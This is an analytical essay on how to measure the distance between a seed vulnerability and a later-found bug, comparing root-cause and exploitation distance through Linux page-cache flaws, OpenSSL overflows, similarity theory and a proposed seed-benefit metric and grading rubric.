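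In one example, a kernel function that sets up a queue for background work can fail when memory runs short, so the code that calls it must check the result. Developers had already added missing checks in 16 places. BUGSTONE examined 197 uses of the function and flagged ten more possible violations. Reviewers confirmed four violations of the rule but considered only three similar to the seed bug, which suggests that code can break the same narrow rule without containing the same mistake.

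Starting from 135 such seeds, BUGSTONE flagged 22,568 possible violations in the kernel. Reviewers checked 400 of them and confirmed 246. Wu and colleagues describe these recurring bugs as having the same root cause, but under the fix test, most are separate bugs because adding a check in one place does not fix the others.

It is less clear who made the mistake with another kernel function, `pm_runtime_get_sync`, which raises a counter that tracks whether a device is in use. Most similar functions raise their counters only when they succeed, but this one does so even when it fails, and callers often forget to lower the counter again. Wu and colleagues cite research that linked the function to more than ninety bugs, although the kernel's code called it only a few hundred times. One could count these bugs as more than ninety separate mistakes by callers or as a single mistake in the function's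 design. If the designers had followed the usual convention, they would probably have prevented most of the bugs.

The same bugs can yield different numbers of causes, depending on how the rules are grouped. *The History Is the Detector* describes BUGSTONE-E2E, a successor to BUGSTONE that extracts rules from fixes for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In Python, for example, thirteen CVEs support a single rule about outside data reaching a system command without proper safeguards. From 2,662 usable cases, the system first produced 1,757 rules covering 266 CWE categories. It then merged overlapping rules and related categories, leaving 1,033 rules in 56 families.

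If each rule represents one root cause, the merger removed 724 causes, or 41%, and some pairs of vulnerabilities that had different causes before it had the same cause afterward. The rules were merged mainly to avoid checking the same code repeatedly, which is sensible for a scanner but doesn't establish that the original mistakes were the same. The paper says that one rule per CVE would be highly redundant, while aggressive merging "can combine distinct root causes".

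The rules also leave out mistakes that don't recur around particular operations, such as one-off design flaws and many timing errors. Two such vulnerabilities share no rule because neither has one, so the lack of a match can't be used to judge how far apart they are.

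## Exploitation distance: how differently two bugs are reached and used

Exploitation distance compares only the attacks that two bugs allow, whatever mistakes caused them. Two bugs that come from the same mistake can give an attacker very different powers, and bugs with unrelated causes can give the attacker the same one.

### The four parts

| Part | Meaning | For the flaw in `read_block` |
|---|---|---|
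| Entry point | Where the attacker's data or request enters the program | An image file |
| Conditions | What else must be true before the flaw has any effect | A user opens the file |
| Capability | What the flaw itself lets the attacker do | Overwrite memory beyond a 256-byte area |
| Final impact | The harm that can follow | A crash, or possibly control of the program |

Security researchers often call the capability a "primitive". It differs from the final impact because the same memory overwrite may only crash one program but give an attacker control of another.

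Bugs that otherwise look alike can also differ in the conditions an attack needs. Dirty Cow (2016) and Dirty Pipe (2022) are Linux flaws that let ordinary users change data they were only allowed to read. Dirty Cow depended on timing, so an attack could take several attempts and sometimes crashed the computer. Kellermann's *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* describes Dirty Pipe as similar to Dirty Cow but easier to exploit.

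The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method of rating severity, covers three of the four parts. Raters record whether the attack is local or remote, how complex it is, what privileges it requires and how badly it affects the system, but not the capability. All eight ratings for Dirty Pipe in the database of GCVE (2022) match those for Copy Fail, a 2026 Linux flaw, in OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), and both flaws score 7.8 out of 10. But almost any local flaw that easily leads to full control would get the same ratings, so a match is weak evidence that two attacks are alike.

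### A pair for each combination

Root-cause distance and exploitation distance can each be near or far, and documented bugs fill all four combinations:

| | Near in exploitation | Far in exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Near in root cause | Fragnesia and one of the two Dirty Frag flaws, all in Linux | Two overflows in OpenSSL; as a limiting case, different attacks on one flaw in the LiLCVE benchmark |
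| Far in root cause | Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail, both in Linux | Copy Fail and the second OpenSSL overflow |

The last pair is the least interesting because two vulnerabilities picked at random would usually be about as far apart. Copy Fail lets someone with an ordinary account take over a Linux computer, whereas the OpenSSL flaw lets a remote machine crash a program with a malformed certificate. The mistakes behind them are also unrelated.

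Fragnesia and the Dirty Frag flaw are both in the kernel's code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic. In *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, James (2026) forwarded the discoverers' announcement to a security mailing list. The announcement describes Fragnesia as a separate bug of the same class with its own patch. In *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026), Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, describes Fragnesia's impact in the same words it uses for Dirty Frag.

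Even this pair differs in its conditions, because Ubuntu's 4.15 and 5.4 kernels needed the Dirty Frag fix but were not vulnerable to Fragnesia. The Dirty Frag flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and Fragnesia 7.8. The kernel's numbering authority set the first score and NVD the second, so the gap may partly reflect who did the rating.

Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, said that the patch for its IPsec flaw had "accidentally activated" Fragnesia, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*.

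### Similar mistakes, different attacks

The OpenSSL pair is a real case of a seed bug leading to a found bug. On October 17, 2022, someone auditing the library reported CVE-2022-3602. Viktor Dukhovni analyzed that flaw the next day and found CVE-2022-3786. Both are overflows in code that decodes email addresses in certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. OpenSSL added this code in version 3.0.0.

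Both bugs have the same entry point, but they differ in what the attacker can write past the end of a memory area. In the seed, the attacker chooses the four bytes that the program writes there. In the found bug, the attacker can make the program write any number of bytes, but each must be a period, according to the advisory from OpenSSL (2022). In *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022), OpenSSL warns that the four chosen bytes might let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, but expects the periods to cause a crash at worst.

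The LiLCVE benchmark goes further by holding the root cause fixed and varying only the attack. Ma, Rong and colleagues built it to test how well AI agents repair software that uses language models (*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Attackers can exploit 41 of its 116 vulnerabilities only through something a language model does, such as writing a harmful database command.

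A repair can stop the published attack without correcting the flaw, so the researchers wrote several attacks for each vulnerability. They created variants of a known proof of concept and kept only those that triggered the same flaw in the vulnerable version and failed against the developers' fixed version. The benchmark has 429 of these security tests, or about 3.7 per vulnerability.

One of the vulnerabilities is in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program that displayed a model's output without removing harmful web code. An AI agent repaired the routine that normally prepares messages for display, which blocked three of the attack variants. But messages that already had their display formatting skipped that routine, so another test attack still succeeded. The developers' own fix restored the cleaning at the point of display, which every message must pass through. If they had released the agent's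 repair instead, somebody could have reported the remaining route as a new vulnerability, much as attackers returned to win32k.

Such repairs seem to be common. Depending on the repair tool, 27% to 44% of the failed repairs kept the program's normal functions working but let at least one attack test succeed. Some of these repairs may have blocked none of the attacks, so the figures don't measure how often a tool closed one route and missed another.

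LiLCVE's variants are different attacks on one bug, so their root-cause distance is zero by design. They show clearly that the attack can change while the cause stays the same, but they are a poor example of a large exploitation distance. The four or more attacks on ChuanhuChatGPT take different routes to the same kind of harm, whereas the OpenSSL bugs differ in what the attacker gains. The rule for keeping variants also doesn't prove that they attack the same bug, because a broad fix can block attacks on a neighboring flaw too.

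### Different mistakes, the same attack

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and programs normally read these copies instead of the disk. Several kernel flaws let an ordinary user change the cached copy of a file that the user only has permission to read. Some files are programs that run with an administrator's privileges, so changing their cached copies can give the user full control of the computer.

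Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail both let an attacker change cached files, but they come from different mistakes. In Dirty Pipe, the kernel failed to reset some flags in a structure that passes data between programs, so old values could remain in them. Copy Fail came from a 2017 optimization to the kernel's cryptography code, which made the code write its results into the same memory that held its input. That memory could include cached files. Developers fixed Dirty Pipe by resetting the flags and Copy Fail by separating input and output again, and neither fix would have helped with the other bug.

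The official labels differ too. Dirty Pipe's record lists CWE-665 (improper initialization), while NVD's *CVE-2026-31431 Detail* lists CWE-669 ("Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres") for Copy Fail. Theori, the security company that discovered Copy Fail, puts the two flaws in the same family but notes that their mechanisms differ.

| Part | Dirty Pipe | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Pipes, which pass data between programs | The kernel's cryptography interface |
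| Conditions | A local account and an unpatched kernel, from version 5.8 | A local account and an unpatched kernel, from version 4.14 |
| Capability | Overwriting the cached copy of a read-only file | Overwriting four bytes of such a copy |
| Final impact | Full control of the computer | Full control of the computer |

The starting version for Copy Fail comes from CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026). CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) gives 4.17 instead, but CIRCL's copy of the CVE record lists the affected versions in more detail.

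Dirty Frag, which became public eight days after Copy Fail, consists of two flaws in the kernel's networking code, one in IPsec and the other in RxRPC, a protocol for a network file system. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, traces both to decryption that overwrites its own input, even when that input is a cached file. Tok suggests the more general cause is that the kernel modifies shared memory in place without checking whether anything else is using it. This also describes Copy Fail, but fits Dirty Pipe much less well.

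A looser description, such as "the kernel changes a cached file that it should only read", would cover all of the bugs. But it describes the result of the mistakes, so it can't show that the root causes are close. The family's usual name, page-cache flaws, also groups the bugs mainly by what an attacker can do with them.

Stanescu (2026), in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*, describes a later member of the family, a flaw in the same components as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. The security company VulnCheck also lists PinTheft, a flaw in another networking protocol, but believes far fewer systems are exposed to it.

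### One bug on two systems

A bug's root cause lies in the code, so anyone who reads the same version of the program can look for it. Exploitation also depends on the platform, the build settings and the defenses around the program. The exploitation distance between two bugs can therefore differ from one computer to another, even though the bugs are the same.

OpenSSL initially rated CVE-2022-3602 as Critical, its highest level. In the week before publication, several organizations tested the flaw on common systems. On some versions of Linux, the four bytes landed in memory that the program hadn't used yet and did no damage. Many modern platforms also detect this type of overflow and stop the program, which turns a possible takeover into a crash. OpenSSL lowered the rating to High but couldn't rule out a takeover on every system, because people compile the library themselves and memory layout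 varies.

This gives at least three possible distances between the seed and the found bug:

| System | Seed, CVE-2022-3602 | Found bug, CVE-2022-3786 | Distance in final impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overflow protection, important data next to the memory area | Possible takeover | Crash | Far |
| Overflow protection | Crash | Crash | Near |
| Unused memory next to the area | No effect | Possible crash, because the overflow can be longer | Moderate |

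The Dirty Frag flaws differ in the conditions they require. In InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim compares the IPsec flaw's capability to Copy Fail's, but the flaw requires a permission that Ubuntu sometimes denies to ordinary users. The RxRPC flaw doesn't need this permission, but it does need a kernel module that most distributions leave out and Ubuntu loads by default. The IPsec flaw is therefore very close to Copy Fail on most distributions, but an attacker can't use it on an Ubuntu machine that denies the permission.

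These conditions probably explain a disagreement about Dirty Frag. Tok writes that neither flaw is reliable enough alone and that an attack must combine them. Canonical's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) calls the flaws independent and warns that blocking only one leaves the other exploitable. One flaw can be enough on a system that meets its conditions, but an attack that works on nearly every distribution needs both.

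The impact also depends on how a computer is set up. Many companies run customers' programs in containers, which separate the programs but share one kernel and one page cache, so a change made from one container can affect the others. Virtual machines have separate kernels, and according to CERT/CC they confine the damage from Copy Fail to a single machine. An exploitation distance is therefore incomplete without a description of the system.

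### Which distance matters more

Maintainers mostly need the root cause, because they have to repair it. People who evaluate discovery skill also have good reason to prefer it. A searcher has to recognize a mistake in the code, and that takes the same skill even if someone later learns that a common compiler makes the bug harmless. OpenSSL lowered its rating of the first bug 15 days after the report, but that did not change Dukhovni's achievement in finding the second.

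However, a seed can help a searcher even if its cause is quite different from the new bug's. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, noticed that cached files could enter the kernel's cryptography code, and suspected that few people had studied where such memory came from. The company's AI tool then searched that code in about an hour and found Copy Fail. Theori doesn't say that Lee started from Dirty Pipe, but anyone who had studied Dirty Pipe could have asked where else the kernel might write to a cached file, and so found a completely different mistake. According to InfoQ, the flaws probably survived because reviewers of this code concentrated on whether the cryptography was correct. If so, knowing which question to ask was a large part of the work, and Dirty Pipe's effect could have suggested it.

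Exploitation distance is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort. Stone wants a thorough fix to force attackers to develop a new exploitation method, among other things. If a bug gives them a familiar capability, they can skip much of that work, even when its root cause is new. Stone also observes that vendors routinely patch vulnerabilities but less often block the techniques attackers use with them. Blocking a technique can protect against undiscovered bugs, which fixing one root cause usually can't.

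A bug's harm also depends on how it can be exploited. The administrator of a shared server needs to know whether an ordinary user can take control, and has little reason to care whether an old flag or an optimization caused the bug. The same bug is much less urgent on a laptop with one user.

Root cause is the better default for judging how much a searcher discovered, although exploitation distance becomes relevant if the searcher also had to produce a working attack. Exploitation distance matters more for deciding how quickly to respond, because a published attack on the seed may need only small changes to work on the found bug if both bugs give an attacker the same capability.

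### Claims that give only one distance

Describing only a bug's cause can exaggerate its danger. For example, someone could accurately describe CVE-2022-3786 as an overflow in the same code as a flaw that OpenSSL had rated Critical. Readers would reasonably fear that an attacker could use it to take over a system, but OpenSSL doesn't expect this bug to allow that on any platform.

A claim about exploitation alone can make people feel safe when they aren't. An administrator who reads that Dirty Frag has "the same effect as Copy Fail" might assume that the temporary protection against Copy Fail still works. That protection disables one cryptography module, which Dirty Frag doesn't need. The same assumption would have been correct for Fragnesia, because disabling the IPsec modules blocks both it and the related Dirty Frag flaw. The effect is much the same in all these cases, so the administrator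 can't use it to predict which protection will carry over.

Describing a bug only by its cause or only by its effect can also distort the credit for its discovery. Copy Fail sounds wholly original when described only as a logic flaw that had gone unnoticed in cryptography code for nine years, but it sounds like a repeat of Dirty Pipe when described only by its effect.

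## Why the separate distances do not combine into one agreed scale

A single number for overall distance would stop people from quoting only the distance that suits them. The case against such a number has four premises: bugs are similar only in some respect, the respects have no common unit, judgments of similarity don't behave like distances, and the people who would assign the grades want different answers. Each premise faces a serious objection. Attacks on processors are also a partial counterexample, because researchers have agreed fairly widely on how to classify them.

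### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) argues that calling two things similar means very little unless you say how they are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help. If any group of things counts as a property its members share, then every pair in a world of *n* things shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. In a world of only three bugs, X, Y and Z, for example, X and Y share two properties because they both belong to the groups {X, Y} and {X, Y, Z}, and each of the other pairs also shares two.

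Someone therefore has to decide which properties matter, and that depends on the purpose of the comparison. In one of Goodman's examples, a pilot compares luggage by weight, its owners by destination, and a bystander by shape and color. Maintainers, evaluators and readers of discovery claims similarly care about different properties when they compare two bugs.

Goodman adds that saying how two things are similar makes the word "similar" unnecessary. "These functions are similar in lacking a length check" means no more than "both functions lack a length check". This is a good reason for a discovery claim to name the shared mistake, whether or not it also gives a grade.

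Because similarity depends on context, no single scale can serve every purpose, though a scale can still be precise for one purpose. Goodman accepts that similarity is definite enough once the context is fixed. If everyone who graded bugs agreed to answer the maintainer's question, they could ignore the properties that only other people care about, but evaluators would then need a second scale.

Choosing a single respect in which to compare bugs may not be enough either. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the C an octave higher or the D beside it. The D is closer in frequency, but the two Cs are the same note in different octaves. Root-cause distance has the same problem, because the SQLite and FFmpeg flaws are close at one level of description and far apart at another.

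### No common unit

Suppose graders have agreed on the purpose and score each distance from 0 to 4. Bug A is in the same function as the seed but has a quite different cause, while Bug B is in another project but repeats nearly the same mistake.

| | Code | Root cause | Exploitation | Total, equal weights | Total, root cause doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Bug B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

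B is farther from the seed than A when all weights are equal, but A is farther once the weight on root cause passes 1.5.

An equal-weight total depends on how the grades are numbered, because the grades only put bugs in order. Graders could rename the root-cause grade 3 as 5 without changing which bugs are farther in root cause. A's total would then be 7, and A would overtake B.

Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argues that there is generally no rate of exchange between respects of similarity. One example, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares a book bound in blue morocco, a kind of leather, with one bound in red morocco. Rebinding the blue book in calf makes it less like the red one. Then changing its color to red makes it more like the red one, but we cannot say whether this restores the original degree of likeness. Likewise, it is hard to say how much closer in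 root cause a bug would have to be to its seed to make up for being in another project.

Some rules avoid weights altogether. If one bug is at least as far from the seed as another in every respect, it is at least as far overall. This rule is safe, but it can't rank A and B. A rule that follows the majority of respects can rank them, but it breaks down with three bugs like these:

| Respect | Nearest to the seed | Middle | Farthest |
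|---|---|---|---|
| Code | X | Y | Z |
| Root cause | Y | Z | X |
| Exploitation | Z | X | Y |

X is nearer than Y in two of the three respects, Y is nearer than Z in two, and Z is nearer than X in two, so majority rule produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Graders could instead order the respects by importance and use the lesser ones only to break ties. But if distance in the code came first, a bug in the seed's function with an unrelated cause would count as nearer than a copy of the seed in the next file.

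Morreau shows that these failures are part of a general problem by adapting the economist Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem, with respects in place of voters. Suppose a rule must handle any combination of rankings, follow the respects when they all agree, and compare two bugs without considering any others. With three or more bugs, such a rule always has a "dictator", a single respect whose ranking the others can never override.

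The theorem assumes that each respect supplies little more than a ranking, or at least nothing that can be compared across respects. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, agree that rankings are not enough, but think overall similarity is still possible if one assumes more about how people measure each respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes how voters can avoid the result by grading the options in a shared language and comparing the median grades. The median grade is 2 for bug A and 1 for bug B, so A is farther, the opposite of the equal-weight result. The median needs no weights, but it requires a 2 in code to mean the same as a 2 in root cause. If graders use very different thresholds, their grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's applies.

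A more practical objection is that people can agree on weights. CVSS severity scores already combine ratings of quite different things, and people use them routinely. Morreau allows that people can invent some exchange rates. Car enthusiasts, for example, could decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the car that James Dean wrecked. A committee could do the same for bugs, and the result might be useful, but the ranking of A and B would then depend on the committee's weights as well as on the bugs.

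### Distances that depend on direction

In mathematics, a distance is normally expected to satisfy three axioms, which make it a metric:

- Minimality: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, and no distance is smaller.
- Symmetry: the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*.
- The triangle inequality: the distance from *a* to *c* is never more than the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*.

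In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human judgments of similarity can violate minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality, the three axioms of a metric distance. The clearest violations concern symmetry. People judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea, and in general a less prominent thing seems more like a prominent one than the reverse.

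Tversky's explanation, the contrast model, treats each thing as a set of features:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

Here *A* ∩ *B* contains the features that *a* and *b* share, *A* − *B* contains those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* contains those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose an obscure bug has four features, a famous one has six, and they share three. If each feature counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of the obscure bug to the famous one is 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The similarity of the famous bug to the obscure one is 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5.

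The effort of finding one bug from another can also depend on which one the search starts from. For example, one flaw might be in a function that forty others call, and a second flaw in one of those callers. A searcher who starts from the second flaw may reach the first by following a single call, but one who starts from the first has forty callers to check.

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Bugs can form the same kind of chain. The flaw in `read_block` is close in code to the next-door bug, which is close in root cause to a use-after-free in another program, but the first and last bugs have almost nothing in common. An agent that uses each found bug as its next seed could therefore end up far from its original seed,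 even if every step looked small.

However, these are mostly facts about how people judge, and a measure doesn't have to copy them. Jaccard distance and any positively weighted sum of metrics satisfy all three axioms. Tversky concedes that examples like Jamaica don't necessarily refute the triangle inequality. Graders can also avoid the problem of direction by always measuring from the seed to the found bug, and ordered grades such as "near" and "far" don't need to form a metric. The premise is a good reason not to add up distances along a chain of bugs, but it is a weak argument against having a scale.

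### Graders with a stake in the answer

Many companies run bug bounty programs that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, but usually only for the first report of a flaw, rejecting later ones as duplicates. Suppose someone reports the copied-function bug while the maintainers are still repairing `read_block`. The company saves money if it calls the report a duplicate, and it can correctly point out that the two functions contain the same mistake. The reporter gets paid only if the bug counts as new, and can reply, also correctly, that it is in another file and needs its own fix. A company that announces an AI discovery has much the same incentive as the reporter to call the bug new, because it gains publicity.

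People with opposed interests can still share a measure. Buyers and sellers of grain want different weights, but they can use the same scales. Bounty programs also have a reason to be fair, because researchers who feel cheated may stop reporting bugs to them.

People's interests matter most when the rules leave room for argument, as adjustable weights do. Anyone who wants bug A to count as farther than bug B only has to argue for a weight above 1.5 on root cause. Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a points system for elections in the eighteenth century, faced a similar complaint about manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is said to have answered indignantly that his scheme was meant for honest people. For bugs, it would be better to publish the weights before anyone has seen the pair and to let an outsider assign the grades. This would leave much less to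 argue about, though it wouldn't remove every bias.

### The tree of processor attacks

Attacks on speculative execution provide the best counterexample to the whole argument. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and running those instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but these "transient" instructions can still leave traces, such as changes to the data held in the cache, the processor's fast memory. An attacker can then infer secrets by timing later memory accesses.

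Spectre and Meltdown, the best-known attacks of this kind, soon had many variants with confusing names. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, sorted them into a tree:

| Level | Spectre | Meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the transient execution | A wrong prediction | An instruction that triggers a fault |
| More specific cause | Which part of the processor made the prediction | Which type of fault occurred |
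| Further division | How the attacker trained the predictor, where training applies | For page faults, which memory permission the attack bypasses |

The tree corrected the classification of at least one attack, which its discoverers had named "Spectre Variant 1.2". A page fault triggers it, so it belongs under Meltdown. Canella and colleagues also tested the gaps in the tree and found six overlooked attacks, two Meltdown attacks and four new ways of training Spectre's predictors. Researchers still use the tree's names. *dfence* (2026), a paper on defenses, studies "Spectre-PHT" and "Spectre-STL", although it extends the second name to cover two variants.

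Canella and colleagues avoided having to choose weights by classifying attacks only by root cause and ignoring the channel through which a secret leaks. They didn't count NetSpectre as a separate variant because it only applies a known attack in a new setting. Their task was also easier because a processor has a limited number of predictors and fault types, so they could list the possible causes in advance and test whether an attack worked on Intel, AMD and ARM chips. Nobody could write such a list for software in general, though it might be possible for a narrow family of bugs.

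Intel's *Refined Speculative Execution Terminology* gives a second classification of the same attacks. It sorts them by how they cross the boundaries between protected parts of a system, because this helps developers work out who has to respond. If an attack bypasses a hardware boundary, the fix is usually in the processor or operating system, and most application developers don't have to change anything. Intel's scheme gives the first two Spectre variants the same labels, but the tree separates them by predictor.

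Intel and the researchers also disagreed about how much was new. Intel's *More Information on Transient Execution Findings* (2018) called the tree an "alternative classification system". It described the Spectre variants as new ways to train structures already known to be exploitable, and concluded that existing defenses were sufficient. Canella and colleagues presented the variants as new attacks and argued that most defenses could not fully stop every variant. Each side's count favored its own position, but their accounts of what was new are compatible because Intel was counting predictors and the researchers were counting ways to train them.

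The tree has also changed. Processors carry out some complex instructions by running small internal programs called microcode. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) found that Intel processors can make wrong predictions inside these programs, and that on some processors this was the real cause of Meltdown-BND, one of the two Meltdown attacks from 2018. The attack looks like Meltdown from outside, but the processor wrongly skips the step that would raise the fault. The paper therefore put Meltdown-BND on a new branch for those processors. Its position relative to other attacks changed although the attack itself had not, and may now depend on the chip. Intel had already grouped Meltdown-BND with the first Spectre variant in its 2018 advice, because the same defense worked for both.

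The tree shows that people can agree on a classification if they choose a narrow subject and compare its members in one respect. It doesn't provide a numerical distance, and counting the steps between two attacks would raise the same problems as counting steps in the CWE hierarchy.

### Seed benefit as a replacement

Another approach is to stop judging likeness and measure how much the seed helps. Run a searcher many times with the seed and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the seed and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

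seed benefit = log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The seed's benefit is measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the success rate. If a model finds a bug in 20% of runs with the seed and 2% without it, the benefit is log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits.

Seed benefit is closely related to conditional description length, the number of bits needed to describe one thing to someone who already has another. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to describe. If the model finds a bug in 2% of runs without the seed and 20% with it, the description shrinks from about 5.6 bits to about 2.3, so the seed saves 3.3 bits. The ideal version of this measure uses the shortest possible description, which no general procedure can calculate. Seed benefit uses the success rates of an actual searcher instead.

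The method counts location, cause and exploitation to the extent that they help, so nobody has to choose weights. It also works for two seeds at once, such as one that suggests where to look and another that suggests what to look for. A company can't change the result by arguing about the word "duplicate", though it could still choose a model or prompt that gives the result it wants.

But the same benefit can describe very different situations:

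| Rate without the seed | Rate with the seed | Seed benefit | Bits the searcher still had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 100% | 3.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2% | 1% | −1 | 6.6 |

The seed helps as much in the second row as in the third, but the searcher still fails 99 times out of 100. The last column is arguably closer to what an evaluator wants to know, so both rates are worth reporting. In the last row, the seed makes the search worse, perhaps by sending the searcher to the wrong file.

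The result also depends on the model. A model that finds a bug in 90% of runs without help can gain at most 0.15 bits from any seed. As models improve, or get more time per run, seeds will therefore appear to matter less, even though the bugs are the same. A model that already knows the seed from its training data may also show little benefit, because it can use that knowledge in the runs where the seed isn't provided.

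Low success rates take many runs to estimate. If the true rate without the seed is 2%, 100 runs will produce two successes on average, but one or four would be unsurprising. With a seeded rate of 20%, one success gives a benefit of 4.3 bits and four give 2.3. There is also a 13% chance of no successes, in which case the formula divides by zero and the researcher can report only a lower bound. No successes in 100 runs suggests, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about 3%, so the benefit is at least about 2.7 bits if the 20% figure is accurate. Hard bugs, which are often the most interesting, are the most likely to have this problem.

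A seed can help reveal a bug for reasons that have little to do with how similar the two are. A detailed advisory may help more than a one-line commit message about the same flaw, and almost any seed from the right file tells the searcher where to look. Comparing the seed with other seeds from the same file would separate some of these effects. A bug can also be nearly identical to its seed and show no benefit. If a model finds an exact copy of the `read_block` flaw in every run without the seed, the seed benefit is zero, just as it is for an unrelated bug that the seed doesn't help reveal.

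## Ordered rubrics and whether raters agree

Measuring seed benefit can take hundreds of runs, which is too many to do for every announced bug. It takes less work to have people read about both bugs and grade the distance with a rubric, a written set of ordered grades with rules for assigning them. A rubric that covers only one respect, such as root cause, needs no weights. But it is useful only if different people who follow its rules usually give the same grade.

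### The abstraction ladder

Trail of Bits includes an "abstraction ladder" in its instructions for variant analysis. Its example is a program that builds a database query by joining a fixed command to text from a web request, which lets an attacker add commands. The searcher starts with a pattern that matches only this code and loosens it in stages:

| Level | What the pattern matches | Expected matches | Suggested use |
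|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The literal code | 1 | Checking a specific fix |
| 1 | The same code with any variable names | 3–5 | Finding copied bugs |
| 2 | The same structure: any query built by joining text to an input | 10–30 | Auditing a component |
| 3 | The security property: any user input that reaches any query | 50–100 or more | Assessing a whole program |

The ladder comes with the stopping rule described earlier, to go no further once more than half the matches are noise.

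Trail of Bits designed the ladder for searching, but it also works easily as a grading scale. A found bug's grade is the lowest level whose pattern matches both it and the seed. The other-path bug gets a 0 because it involves the very same line as the seed. The copied-function bug gets a 0 if the faulty line is unchanged, or a 1 if the developer renamed its variables. The bug in the audio player gets a 3. The next-door bug gets no grade, because no pattern for unchecked lengths, however loose, matches a use of freed memory.

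These grades depend on the order in which the searcher loosens the pattern. Say that bug P has the seed's structure but different names, while bug Q keeps the names but has a different structure. Each level keeps the changes made at earlier levels, so the two possible orders give opposite results:

| | Names first, then structure | Structure first, then names |
|---|---|---|
| Bug P | 1 | 2 |
| Bug Q | 2 | 1 |

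Fixing the order in advance would make the grades repeatable, but the order would still be arbitrary. Fixing it would also conflict with Trail of Bits's advice to undo a change that produces too much noise and try a different one. Two careful searchers who follow that advice can therefore make different sequences of changes from the same seed.

The stopping rule can't define what counts as a variant either. In a program where developers have protected most queries, a level 3 pattern produces mostly noise, so the searcher stops at level 2. In a carelessly written program, the same pattern might find mostly real flaws. The same mistake could then count as a variant in the careless program but not in the protected one.

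### An illustrative rubric

There doesn't seem to be a published rubric for grading how far a found bug is from its seed. Dong and colleagues' definition of a variant allows only a yes or no. *VulInstruct* (2025) comes closer. It describes a vulnerability detection system in which a language model scores past vulnerability cases from 1 to 10 for their relevance to a piece of code. A 10 means that the vulnerability type, trigger conditions and code patterns are almost identical, and a 3 or less means that the case is basically useless as a reference. But the scale measures how useful an old case is for examining new code, and it combines several kinds of similarity into one number with no rule for when they conflict.

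The five-grade rubric below is our own untested illustration. It covers only root cause, and the grade depends on how much of the seed's fix would carry over to the found bug.

| Grade | Relation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same bug | A fix that corrects only the seed's root cause also removes the found bug. |
| 1 | Repeated mistake | The found bug needs its own fix, but the seed's fix would work there with different names and fixed values. |
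| 2 | Same missing safeguard | Both bugs lack the same safeguard on the same kind of operation, but the found bug needs a newly written fix. |
| 3 | Same broad type | One CWE entry fits both mistakes, but the safeguard or the operation differs. |
| 4 | Unrelated mistake | None of the other descriptions fits. |

Raters write the location next to the grade, as in "1, other project". They also follow five rules:

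1. Write down the seed's root cause before reading about the found bug, using only what people knew about the seed before the found bug's discovery.
2. Compare the mistakes, and ignore where and how the programs crash.
3. If the seed is known to contain several mistakes, use the one closest to the found bug.
4. If two grades still fit, give the lower one and record the other.
5. If nobody has identified a flaw in the seed, don't give a grade.

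Trail of Bits has a useful template for the first rule, in which the searcher names the untrusted data, the dangerous operation it reaches and the missing protection. The second rule follows *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known vulnerabilities. The audit compares flaws by root cause because one flaw can cause different crashes in different places, and separate flaws can cause failures in the same function.

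The fourth rule makes it harder to make a discovery look original. But it would also help a company that wants to reject a report as a duplicate, which is one reason to record the higher grade too.

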